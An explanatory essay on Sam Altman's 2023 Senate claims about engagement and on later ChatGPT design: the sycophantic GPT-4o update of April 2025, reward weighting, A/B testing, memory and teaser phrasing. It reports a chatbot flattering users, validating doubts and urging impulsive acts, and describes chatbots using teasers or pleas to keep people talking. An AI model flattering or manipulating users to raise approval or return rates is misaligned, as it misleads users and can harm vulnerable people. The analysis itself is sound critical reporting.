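# Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony on engagement and the later design of ChatGPT

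## What Altman told the Senate in May 2023

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2023 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The company's best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in November 2022. The Associated Press (2023) described it as a free tool that gives "convincingly human-like responses" to questions, and according to Prakash (2023) it had 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI also sold a subscription, ChatGPT Plus, and charged software developers to build on its models.

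On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He said that OpenAI tried not to design for engagement, had no advertising business and would be glad if people used its products less. Engagement means how long people stay on a product, how many messages they send and how often they return. Critics have since argued that OpenAI built and sold ChatGPT differently from how he had described.

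Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, swore in the witnesses before they spoke, so Altman gave his spoken answers under oath. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, posted a rush transcript the same day and advised readers to check quotations against the video. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the official printed record of the hearing. The two texts differ in one important place on engagement. In the rush transcript, Altman says that OpenAI "wouldn't have" an ad-based business model, while in the official record he says "we don't have" one. It is fairer to hold him to the official wording, which only describes OpenAI's business model in May 2023, whereas "wouldn't have" sounds like a policy.

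Senators raised the harms of social media as a warning about AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, conceded in his opening remarks that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and wanted to act on AI before the harms arrived. Richard Durbin, chairman of the full committee, listed child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales among the results of giving a young industry leeway. He said he wasn't sure he was happy with the outcome, and Altman replied, "Me, either." Later that morning, according to Hendrix's transcript, Altman told Senator Amy Klobuchar that the comparison to social media was tempting but wrong, since ChatGPT is a tool that a person uses alone.

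### The three exchanges

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the first to raise the subject of attention. He asked the witnesses to imagine a model trained on the personal data that Google, Meta and other platforms collect, one that would know exactly what holds each person's attention. He thought such a system could supercharge the "war for clicks" from which the platforms make their money. Altman agreed that this was a concern, but said that OpenAI did not earn its money from advertising and so was not compiling profiles of its users. He said it was not trying to get them to use the product more, either. "Actually, we'd love it if they'd use it less," he said, "because we don't have enough GPUs," referring to the specialized chips that run AI models.

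Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, spoke next. "Hypertargeting of advertising is definitely going to come," he said. He granted that ads had not been OpenAI's business, but said the company was now working for Microsoft and he didn't know what Microsoft had in mind. Near the end of the hearing, he said that Altman's values had become clear that day, yet "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them". Marcus was worried that one executive's values do not bind whoever controls the company next, not that Altman was insincere. OpenAI's answer is in its written statement for the hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which describes Microsoft as an investor with no board seat and no control, and OpenAI as an independent company under its nonprofit.

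Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, raised the subject in connection with children. Altman told him that users had to be 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, but that people often get around such rules, so OpenAI tries to make the product safe for children who do. Ossoff replied that companies that earn more when people use their products longer and more intensely build them to maximize everyone's engagement, including children's, often with perverse results. He advised Altman to address the problem early.

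Time had run out, but Altman asked to respond. "I think we try to design systems that do not maximize for engagement," he said. He immediately added, "we're so short on GPUs, the less people use our products, the better." He said OpenAI did not run on advertising and was not trying to get people to use its products "more and more", which made it "a different shape than ad-supported social media". He also volunteered that these systems can influence people in obvious and subtle ways, and that this matters particularly for children.

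Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, praised OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its cap on investors' profits, then asked whether the company would ever run ads to earn those investors a return. "I wouldn't say never," Altman replied. He said there might be people OpenAI wanted to serve for whom "there's no other model that works", but that he really liked having subscriptions. Booker then moved on to corporate concentration.

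After the hearing, Durbin sent Altman written questions. One quoted a young witness whose health had suffered as her screen time rose, and asked whether companies could deploy AI without worsening children's mental health. Altman replied on 22 June, in *Questions for the Record* (2023), that OpenAI does not sell ads, build user profiles or try to maximize the time people spend with its products. He wrote that many of the best sessions were short because ChatGPT had quickly done what the person asked, and that OpenAI focused on being "useful, not addictive". He did not mention the chip shortage in this answer, and he wrote only about time, although he had spoken to Ossoff about engagement.

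### Five claims, none of them a promise

Altman's remarks on engagement come down to five claims, which differ in what they commit OpenAI to.

| Claim | Kind of statement | Ground Altman gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tries to design systems that do not maximize for engagement | Intention, offered as current practice | At the hearing, the chip shortage and the lack of ads; in June, usefulness |
| It has no advertising model | Fact about the present, with the future left open | Income from subscribers and developers |
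| It does not build user profiles | Fact about the present | The lack of ads |
| It is not pushing people to use ChatGPT more | Description of present aims | The lack of ads and the chip shortage |
| It would prefer that people used it less | Present preference | The chip shortage |

In the same reply to Ossoff, Altman made a promise about requirements for how developers set the values of AI systems, calling them something "we'll do ourselves, regulation or not". He used no such language about ads or engagement, and he expressly declined to rule out ads in his reply to Booker.

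The design aim is the most important of the five and the hardest to test. "I think we try" allows for failure, and a single heavily used feature would not refute it. Evidence about motive would refute it, such as a record of OpenAI choosing one design over another because it raised usage, with the benefit to users secondary or irrelevant.

In his spoken answer and his June letter, Altman said without qualification that OpenAI does not build profiles of its users. His written testimony made a narrower claim, that OpenAI does not use people's data to build profiles "for the purposes of advertising, promoting our services, or selling data". That wording leaves room for keeping information about a user in order to serve that user, and OpenAI was reportedly already planning to do so. *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023) describes a private meeting with developers in London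 about a week after the hearing, at which Altman reportedly said that one goal for 2023 was to let ChatGPT remember past conversations. The account comes from a blog post by one participant, Raza Habib, who took it down at OpenAI's request. If it is accurate, the unqualified claim was unlikely to stay true for long, at least on an ordinary reading of "profile".

### Why the reasons matter

OpenAI did have a shortage of GPUs. According to Habib, as relayed by Kahn, it had made the company's services slower and less reliable and had delayed new features. In March, OpenAI had announced a version of GPT-4, then its best model, that accepted longer inputs, but few customers could use it yet. With capacity fixed, every extra conversation competed with the others for computing power. Subscribers also paid a flat monthly fee however many messages they sent, so heavy use added to OpenAI's costs without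 adding revenue. Altman therefore had good commercial reasons that spring to want people to use ChatGPT a little less.

But Altman wanted people to use ChatGPT less because computing capacity was short. He still wanted them to come back, and he was looking for more capacity. In *Big Tech has a troubling stranglehold on Artificial Intelligence*, the columnist Olson quoted the testimony and called it a "startling admission" that Altman didn't really want people to use ChatGPT. She was writing about the power of the companies that own the chips, not the design of the chatbot, and in the version that ran in Newsday she expected the shortage to "eventually ease".

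The shortage of computing power eased less than Altman's wish for people to use OpenAI's products less. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, but she still called computing power "the scarcest resource in AI". Unlike Altman in 2023, she concluded that OpenAI would have won customers and revenue faster with more chips. Altman had come to share this view by then. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reported him saying that OpenAI had better models it could not offer because it lacked the capacity, while planning for "billions" of daily users. In written testimony to another Senate committee in May 2025, OpenAI presented more than 500 million weekly users as an achievement.

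Altman's phrase "the less people use our products" could mean fewer users or less use by each user, and a company can want more users without trying to get each of them to use its products more. Friar's comments are harder to reconcile with what he said. Writing about AI agents and automated workflows, she welcomed a move "from novelty to habit" in which use grows deeper and more persistent, because that predictability strengthens OpenAI's finances.

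The subscription business was a stronger reason than the chip shortage, though Altman told Booker that it too could change, and in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads. Even without ads, subscriptions remove only part of the incentive that worried Ossoff. A company that sells a monthly plan earns nothing extra from longer chats, but it needs customers to renew, and people seldom renew a product they have stopped using. Friar also counts usage-based fees from developers among OpenAI's sources of income, and those rise directly with volume.

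If OpenAI avoids maximizing engagement because doing so is bad for people, that principle should hold even when GPUs are plentiful or revenue comes from a different source. At the hearing, Altman stated the principle and cited the GPU shortage in consecutive sentences, which gave the principle a supporting reason that would no longer apply once the shortage ended. The June letter's phrase "useful, not addictive" does not depend on a shortage, so the letter is the better guide to what OpenAI wanted the Senate to rely on.

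### What counts as engagement

"Engagement" covers several measures, and one can rise while another falls. Time spent, the measure people most often associate with social media, is the number of minutes a person uses a product. Return rate is the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month. A company can also count messages or record whether users approve of an answer, for instance by pressing a thumbs-up button. Approval is not strictly a measure of use, but people tend to return to products they like.

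Suppose a woman uses a chatbot for one hour every Sunday, and after a redesign she uses it for five minutes every day. Her weekly time falls from 60 minutes to 35, but she now uses it seven days a week instead of one. A company that looked only at minutes would think it was losing her. Judged by daily return, the redesign is a success, and the company could truthfully tell a senator that it does not try to maximize time spent.

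In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also wrote that it pays attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but the number alone does not show whether someone returned because the last answer fixed a spreadsheet or out of habit or loneliness.

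A company maximizes for engagement when it chooses designs because they raise measures such as its return rate, whether or not they serve the user. It can track these measures without maximizing them. For example, a company that tracks its return rate but rejects a change that would raise it by flattering people is doing what Altman described. If it shipped the change, it would no longer be doing what he described, even if the average session got shorter.

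This is why the change from "engagement" to "time" in the June letter matters. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also uses the narrower term. Its principles, as Reece (2026) quoted them on his blog, include the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI could follow that principle and still act against the broader statement Altman made to Ossoff.

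Seeking user approval can do the same damage even when people spend less time with the chatbot. A chatbot may earn a thumbs-up in two minutes by praising a bad business plan. In the August 2025 post, OpenAI conceded that an update to GPT-4o earlier that year had made ChatGPT too agreeable. It said it was getting better at measuring whether answers are useful in the long run, not just whether users liked them at the time.

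## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the measures behind it

The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. It was a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Many users thought the personality had got worse. Over the weekend, they posted examples of the chatbot being so relentlessly positive that it put them off (Nolan, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". It told other people they were geniuses. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI later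 acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Within days, in a post that the software developer Willison copied to his blog, Altman conceded that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", although he still thought parts of it were very good. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

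The version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was also sycophantic. It was one of the last couple of updates Altman had written about. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, reported that the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding, and that the company did not want to lose those gains. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left some of it in place for hundreds of millions of people.

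On 29 April, OpenAI wrote in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Three days later it published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes both the training and the decision to launch.

### How approval outweighed the check on flattery

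OpenAI takes a base model trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Each kind of score is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, is safe, pleases users and follows the Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

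The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also click thumbs-up on answers that please them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The company did not publish the weights it gave each signal, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is approval's share of the total weight, the candid answer's combined score is 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*, or 0.8 − 0.3*w*, and the flattering answer's is 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*, or 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when *w* is more than one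 third.

| Share of weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

When user approval gets more than one third of the weight, training pushes the model towards flattery. The primary signal is as accurate as before and still gives the candid answer the higher score, but it now has too little weight to offset approval. The threshold also depends on how users rate the answers. If they had given the candid answer 0.7 for approval instead of 0.5, training would have favoured flattery only when approval had more than half the weight.

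Real training involves many prompts, each with its own tipping point, and a model can also learn to exploit a signal. Lambert (2025), a researcher who writes about how companies train chatbots, suspects in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that this happened. He thinks OpenAI probably trained a separate model to predict users' clicks, and that this predictor gave high scores too easily. In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards will increase whichever is easiest to increase.

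The clicks may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and its early assessment was that changes that looked good individually had together made the model too flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects further details from two employees. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback.

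OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o on what users liked before April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported this for the Wall Street Journal in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People who worked on the model told the reporters that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", and some of them had warned early on that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. The thumbs-up signal was therefore added to training that already relied heavily on user approval. By emphasizing this one new signal, OpenAI's account of 2 May makes the problem look more recent than it was.

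### How the update passed review

OpenAI tested each new version of GPT-4o in several ways. It ran offline tests, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step the company informally called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, which gave different versions to different users and compared what they did.

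OpenAI's post of 2 May lists three kinds of measure used in its A/B tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and "usage patterns". The list begins with "such as", so there may have been others, and OpenAI did not define "usage patterns". Lambert's summary of the post replaces that phrase with "engagement time", but OpenAI did not say that it measured time.

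Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The reporters give no figure for the increase. If the employees are right, the usage patterns included return rate.

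The vibe check went less well. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH "off" because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account. It wrote that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, where the worry was more about tone and style. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work. But if the team was already discussing sycophancy by name when OpenAI decided to launch, the company had a clearer warning than its post suggests.

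OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had developed such a test in 2022. Without one, OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and the unease of a few experienced people. By its own account, it launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later it called this the wrong decision.

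### What OpenAI was counting

Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT by 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track, among other things, how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. The decision was controversial inside a company of researchers, some of whom asked why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. So OpenAI was probably already measuring engagement closely when Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the company tried not to maximize it. Measuring engagement is compatible with what he said. But by April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

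Schechner and colleagues found the same attention to daily use. Internal dashboards showed how much GPT-4o contributed to the number of daily users, and managers celebrated the figures at staff meetings. Training on users' preferences had raised these figures sharply. One person who worked on the model called the effect "a 'wow' bump". Early versions trained heavily in this way had shown little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. On this public website, visitors compare answers from two models and pick the one they like. Some of what visitors liked may have been real improvement that a science test would miss, such as clearer writing, but flattery would have produced the same pattern.

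The New York Times investigation was mainly about harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and the cases alone cannot show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. The reporters also make the broader charge that a series of updates in 2025 raised usage while putting some users at risk. They don't cite Altman's testimony. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told them that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals" and looks at whether users return because that shows it is useful. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement".

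In October 2025, after a less flattering model had replaced GPT-4o as the default, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who could read the message, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Platformer also reported the target, and added that ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer.

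A target for daily users is partly a target for engagement, because OpenAI could meet it either by attracting new people or by getting existing users to come back on more days. Palazzolo and Drew reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that the company's leaders had also hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that ChatGPT later reached a new high of 910 million. Friar wrote in January 2026 that both daily and weekly numbers were still setting records.

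In early December, Altman raised the alert to "code red" in a memo to employees, delaying other projects, including advertising, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). According to passages that Low reproduces from the Journal, he told them to do this through "better use of user signals" and gave the top of LM Arena as an example of where OpenAI should be. Such signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took the memo to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy in return for engagement, which goes further than the memo does. Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of user signals and could now have the benefits. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, "multiple safety systems" and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming overly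 agreeable.

### Engagement or a bad measure of usefulness

Soon after the rollback, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the episode showed something worse than a faulty update. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI is "optimizing for engagement" and warning that this leads to "increasingly misaligned models", meaning models whose aims move further from what people want of them. As Semafor reports it, he was criticizing how OpenAI trains its models, and his criticism did not involve the Senate testimony. Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, compared flattering chatbots to the endless video feeds of TikTok and Instagram. He thought people had objected to the April model because its flattery was clumsy, and that AI companies would still have every incentive to flatter users skillfully.

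Lambert disagreed with the many people in his field who thought OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose. He called the episode "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". In his view, OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had improved its tests, and its staff had trusted the numbers over a hunch, as researchers are trained to do. He also pointed out that longer use raises OpenAI's costs. He granted that there was pressure to retain users, but said the people who shape models' behaviour at the leading companies had told him it wasn't "remotely on their radar".

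They may well have been telling the truth, but the choice of which version to release also shapes what users get. At OpenAI, that choice drew on A/B tests that, according to the four employees, measured whether users came back each day. If a company trains five candidates without considering retention and then releases the one that brings people back most often, it has still selected its product for retention.

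On the events of April alone, Lambert's argument is stronger. OpenAI had reason to believe that HH both raised usage and served its users, because HH had scored well on intelligence and safety and people preferred its answers. OpenAI then withdrew it within days, despite the higher return rate. Public ridicule gave the company a selfish reason to do so, but these events don't show it choosing usage over users' interests.

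OpenAI can't use the same defence for what it did afterwards, because it had learned in April that a more flattering chatbot can bring people back more often. Its August 2025 post rejected only time spent and clicks as measures of success, and still treated people coming back as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH, a version from the company's own tests, is a counterexample. If the employees' account is right, people returned to it more often, even though OpenAI later described its answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

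The better argument in the August post is commercial. OpenAI wrote that its goals and its users' goals are aligned, since people whom ChatGPT really helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". On that view, flattery that users tire of after a month would be bad business, and a company that looked at satisfaction over a year would have reason to avoid it. But some people don't tire of it. OpenAI also announced reminders that encourage users to take a break during long sessions, which a company determined to hold their attention would be unlikely to add. The reminders address time spent, however, and a person who takes a break and returns the next morning still counts as a daily user.

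Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had been concerned since 2020, when she tested how OpenAI's technology responded to people in distress.

### What OpenAI changed

In a post on 2 May 2025, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, including deception and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider letting volunteers try some updates first. It also promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT and publish their known limitations. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI says it has also adjusted its training to keep user feedback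 from having too much influence.

OpenAI reported good first results in the GPT-5 system card, the safety document released with the model in August 2025. The main chat model scored 0.052 on an offline test of sycophancy, where lower is better, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. The A/B results matter more, because OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy in the kind of test in which it had gone undetected in April. Some users found GPT-5 cold and wanted GPT-4o back.

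ChatGPT's 2026 models are harder to compare. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May for the model that was then ChatGPT's default, contains no sycophancy score. The list of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for the models that replaced it, doesn't include a sycophancy test either. OpenAI may still run such tests privately. Both cards cover emotional reliance, which means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that harms or displaces other parts of a person's life. OpenAI simulates long conversations with difficult users and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policy. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961, against 0.989 for its predecessor, a decline that OpenAI did not consider statistically significant. The test is related to sycophancy but doesn't measure it, since a chatbot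 can praise a bad business plan without encouraging emotional reliance.

The August card also shows how OpenAI now handles a conflict between its tests. On simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor, scoring 0.901 against 0.967. OpenAI still released it, citing trials with real users in which it had seen no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. In April 2025 OpenAI had also let good results from live users override a warning from another source. But the newer trials counted bad answers, while the results that led OpenAI to release HH measured how much people liked it and how often they came back.

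## Memory, a warmer personality and companionship in ChatGPT

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much longer memory two weeks before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The memory feature carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. It gives people a reason to return that doesn't depend on flattery, because they have less to explain to a chatbot that already has details about their work and family.

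### What ChatGPT remembers

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of users in February 2024. At first ChatGPT saved individual details, either because a user asked it to or because it picked them up on its own. For example, it could remember that a user's toddler loved jellyfish and use that later to suggest a birthday card. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a post the company has kept updating, dates the expansion of memory to 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT became able to draw on all of a person's past conversations, whether or not anyone had asked it to remember them. Paying subscribers got this first, and free users got a lighter version from 3 June.

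OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, which the company calls dreaming, that goes through a user's chat history and writes up what seems worth knowing. ChatGPT then uses these notes when they are likely to improve an answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the flash will set its own exposure. ChatGPT gives a general shopping list without memory, but with memory it names the photographer's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a particular part. According to Thurrott, a technology news site, OpenAI began releasing a rebuilt version of the system on 4 June 2026. The new version updates old information, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went.

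Memory can also add unwanted details to a response. Willison (2025), who writes about using these tools every day, asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, and ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay, a town it associated with him from earlier chats. He disliked what he called its "dossier" on him, mainly because he wanted to control what went into each request.

Users can turn memory off, correct it, or open a temporary chat that doesn't add to it. Removing a single fact is harder. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and turning memory off does not delete old chats. The fact may also be in an uploaded file or a connected Gmail account. ChatGPT shows a summary of what it remembers, but the summary can omit details that still affect answers. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use limited context from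 past chats for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

### Whether this is a user profile

In 2023 Altman told the Senate, without qualification, that OpenAI did not build profiles of its users. OpenAI's caption for the memory summary describes a "personalized overview of a user's work, hobbies, travel interests, and community involvement". Most people would call that a profile, so his claim is no longer true as stated.

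His narrower written testimony has held up better, because it ruled out only profiles built for purposes such as advertising. Senator Hawley had worried about a system that learns what holds each person's attention so that a platform can sell that attention. A memory that helps a photographer buy the right part benefits the photographer, who can also read and correct much of it. But a company can use the same record both to help users and to sell their attention. The difference between these uses is OpenAI's policy on who may use the record and for what, which began to matter more when ads arrived in 2026.

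Personalization can also raise engagement without advertisers. When OpenAI expanded memory, it told users, "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes." Altman wrote the same day, in a post that Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reproduces, that he was excited about AI systems that "get to know you over your life". Someone who has spent two years telling ChatGPT about a business would lose a lot by moving to a rival, even a slightly better one. This gives OpenAI a commercial advantage that grows with use. It doesn't prove that OpenAI built memory to keep people from leaving, since not having to repeat yourself is an obvious benefit and a company indifferent to engagement would probably have built it too.

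### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI said some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and way of talking. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had grown attached to GPT-4o, which it describes as complacent and people-pleasing.

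That weekend, Altman wrote on X that the attachment felt "different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. He wrote that he would be proud if people relied heavily on ChatGPT and their lives got better by their own standards. He thought it would be bad if ChatGPT left them feeling better while steering them away from their long-term well-being, or if someone wanted to use it less and felt unable to.

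This standard is more thoughtful but looser than the one he gave the Senate. In 2023 he said he would like people to use ChatGPT less, but by 2025 he welcomed heavy use if it was good for them.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. If that figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates how attached people were to the model, because most users had no subscription and could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI kept the model available to software developers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who were trying to recreate it for themselves, and cites a psychologist who attributed the difficulty of letting go partly to "feel-good hormones".

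The retirement counts in OpenAI's favor, because a company that cared only about engagement would have hesitated to withdraw the model that its most devoted users were begging it to keep. But OpenAI still catered to what those users had liked. It wrote that their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with a "Friendly" style and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

### The plan for adult conversations

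In 2023 Altman told the Senate that ChatGPT refused all requests for sexual content. In August 2025, when the interviewer Cleo Abram asked him to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning, he answered that OpenAI hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT yet.

Two months later, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Evidently anticipating criticism, he said in the same post that ChatGPT should act like a friend if a user wanted it to, but "not because we are usage-maxxing".

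OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic mode twice. In January 2026 it still reported progress towards a version for adults, based on the principle of "treating adults like adults". In March it shelved the erotic mode indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times. According to Android Authority, the company said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the project still had no launch date and that the restrictions remained.

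OpenAI has, for now, held back a feature that its chief executive had treated as good for growth. Given the pressure from investors, it is hard to attribute the decision to principle alone.

### Answers that invite another message

ChatGPT often ends an answer by offering to do something else. Many of these offers are useful. Someone who asks how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake may be glad of an offer to adjust the recipe for a smaller tin. But if ChatGPT offers to reveal the one mistake that ruins most sponges, it could have included that in the answer, and the person has to send another message to get it.

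On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then a ChatGPT model for everyday conversation, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list examples including "You'll never believe…" and a promise to tell the user three things. TechRound called such phrases "cliffhanger hooks" in a criticism of the chatbot's style that did not cite Altman's testimony.

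OpenAI did not explain where the teasers had come from or how far it had reduced them. In its notes from 3 March, less than two weeks earlier, the company said GPT-5.3 Instant had fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and other phrasing that interrupts the flow of a conversation. A model that learns to avoid dead ends might also learn to leave every answer open, which could explain the teasers, but this is a guess. On 5 March, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model for harder work, as needing "less back and forth".

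De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School tested a stronger form of the same device in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In experiments with 3,300 American adults, people whose chatbot answered a goodbye with a plea or a teaser then engaged up to 14 times as much as people whose chatbot let them leave. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. The researchers took these tactics from companion apps, not ChatGPT, but their result is a good reason not to treat an extra message as a sign of satisfaction.

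### What the studies show about emotional reliance

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. They found that emotional conversations were rare overall and that a small group of heavy users accounted for a large share of them.

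The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), was a randomized trial. Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, for a total of nine groups. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less with other people.

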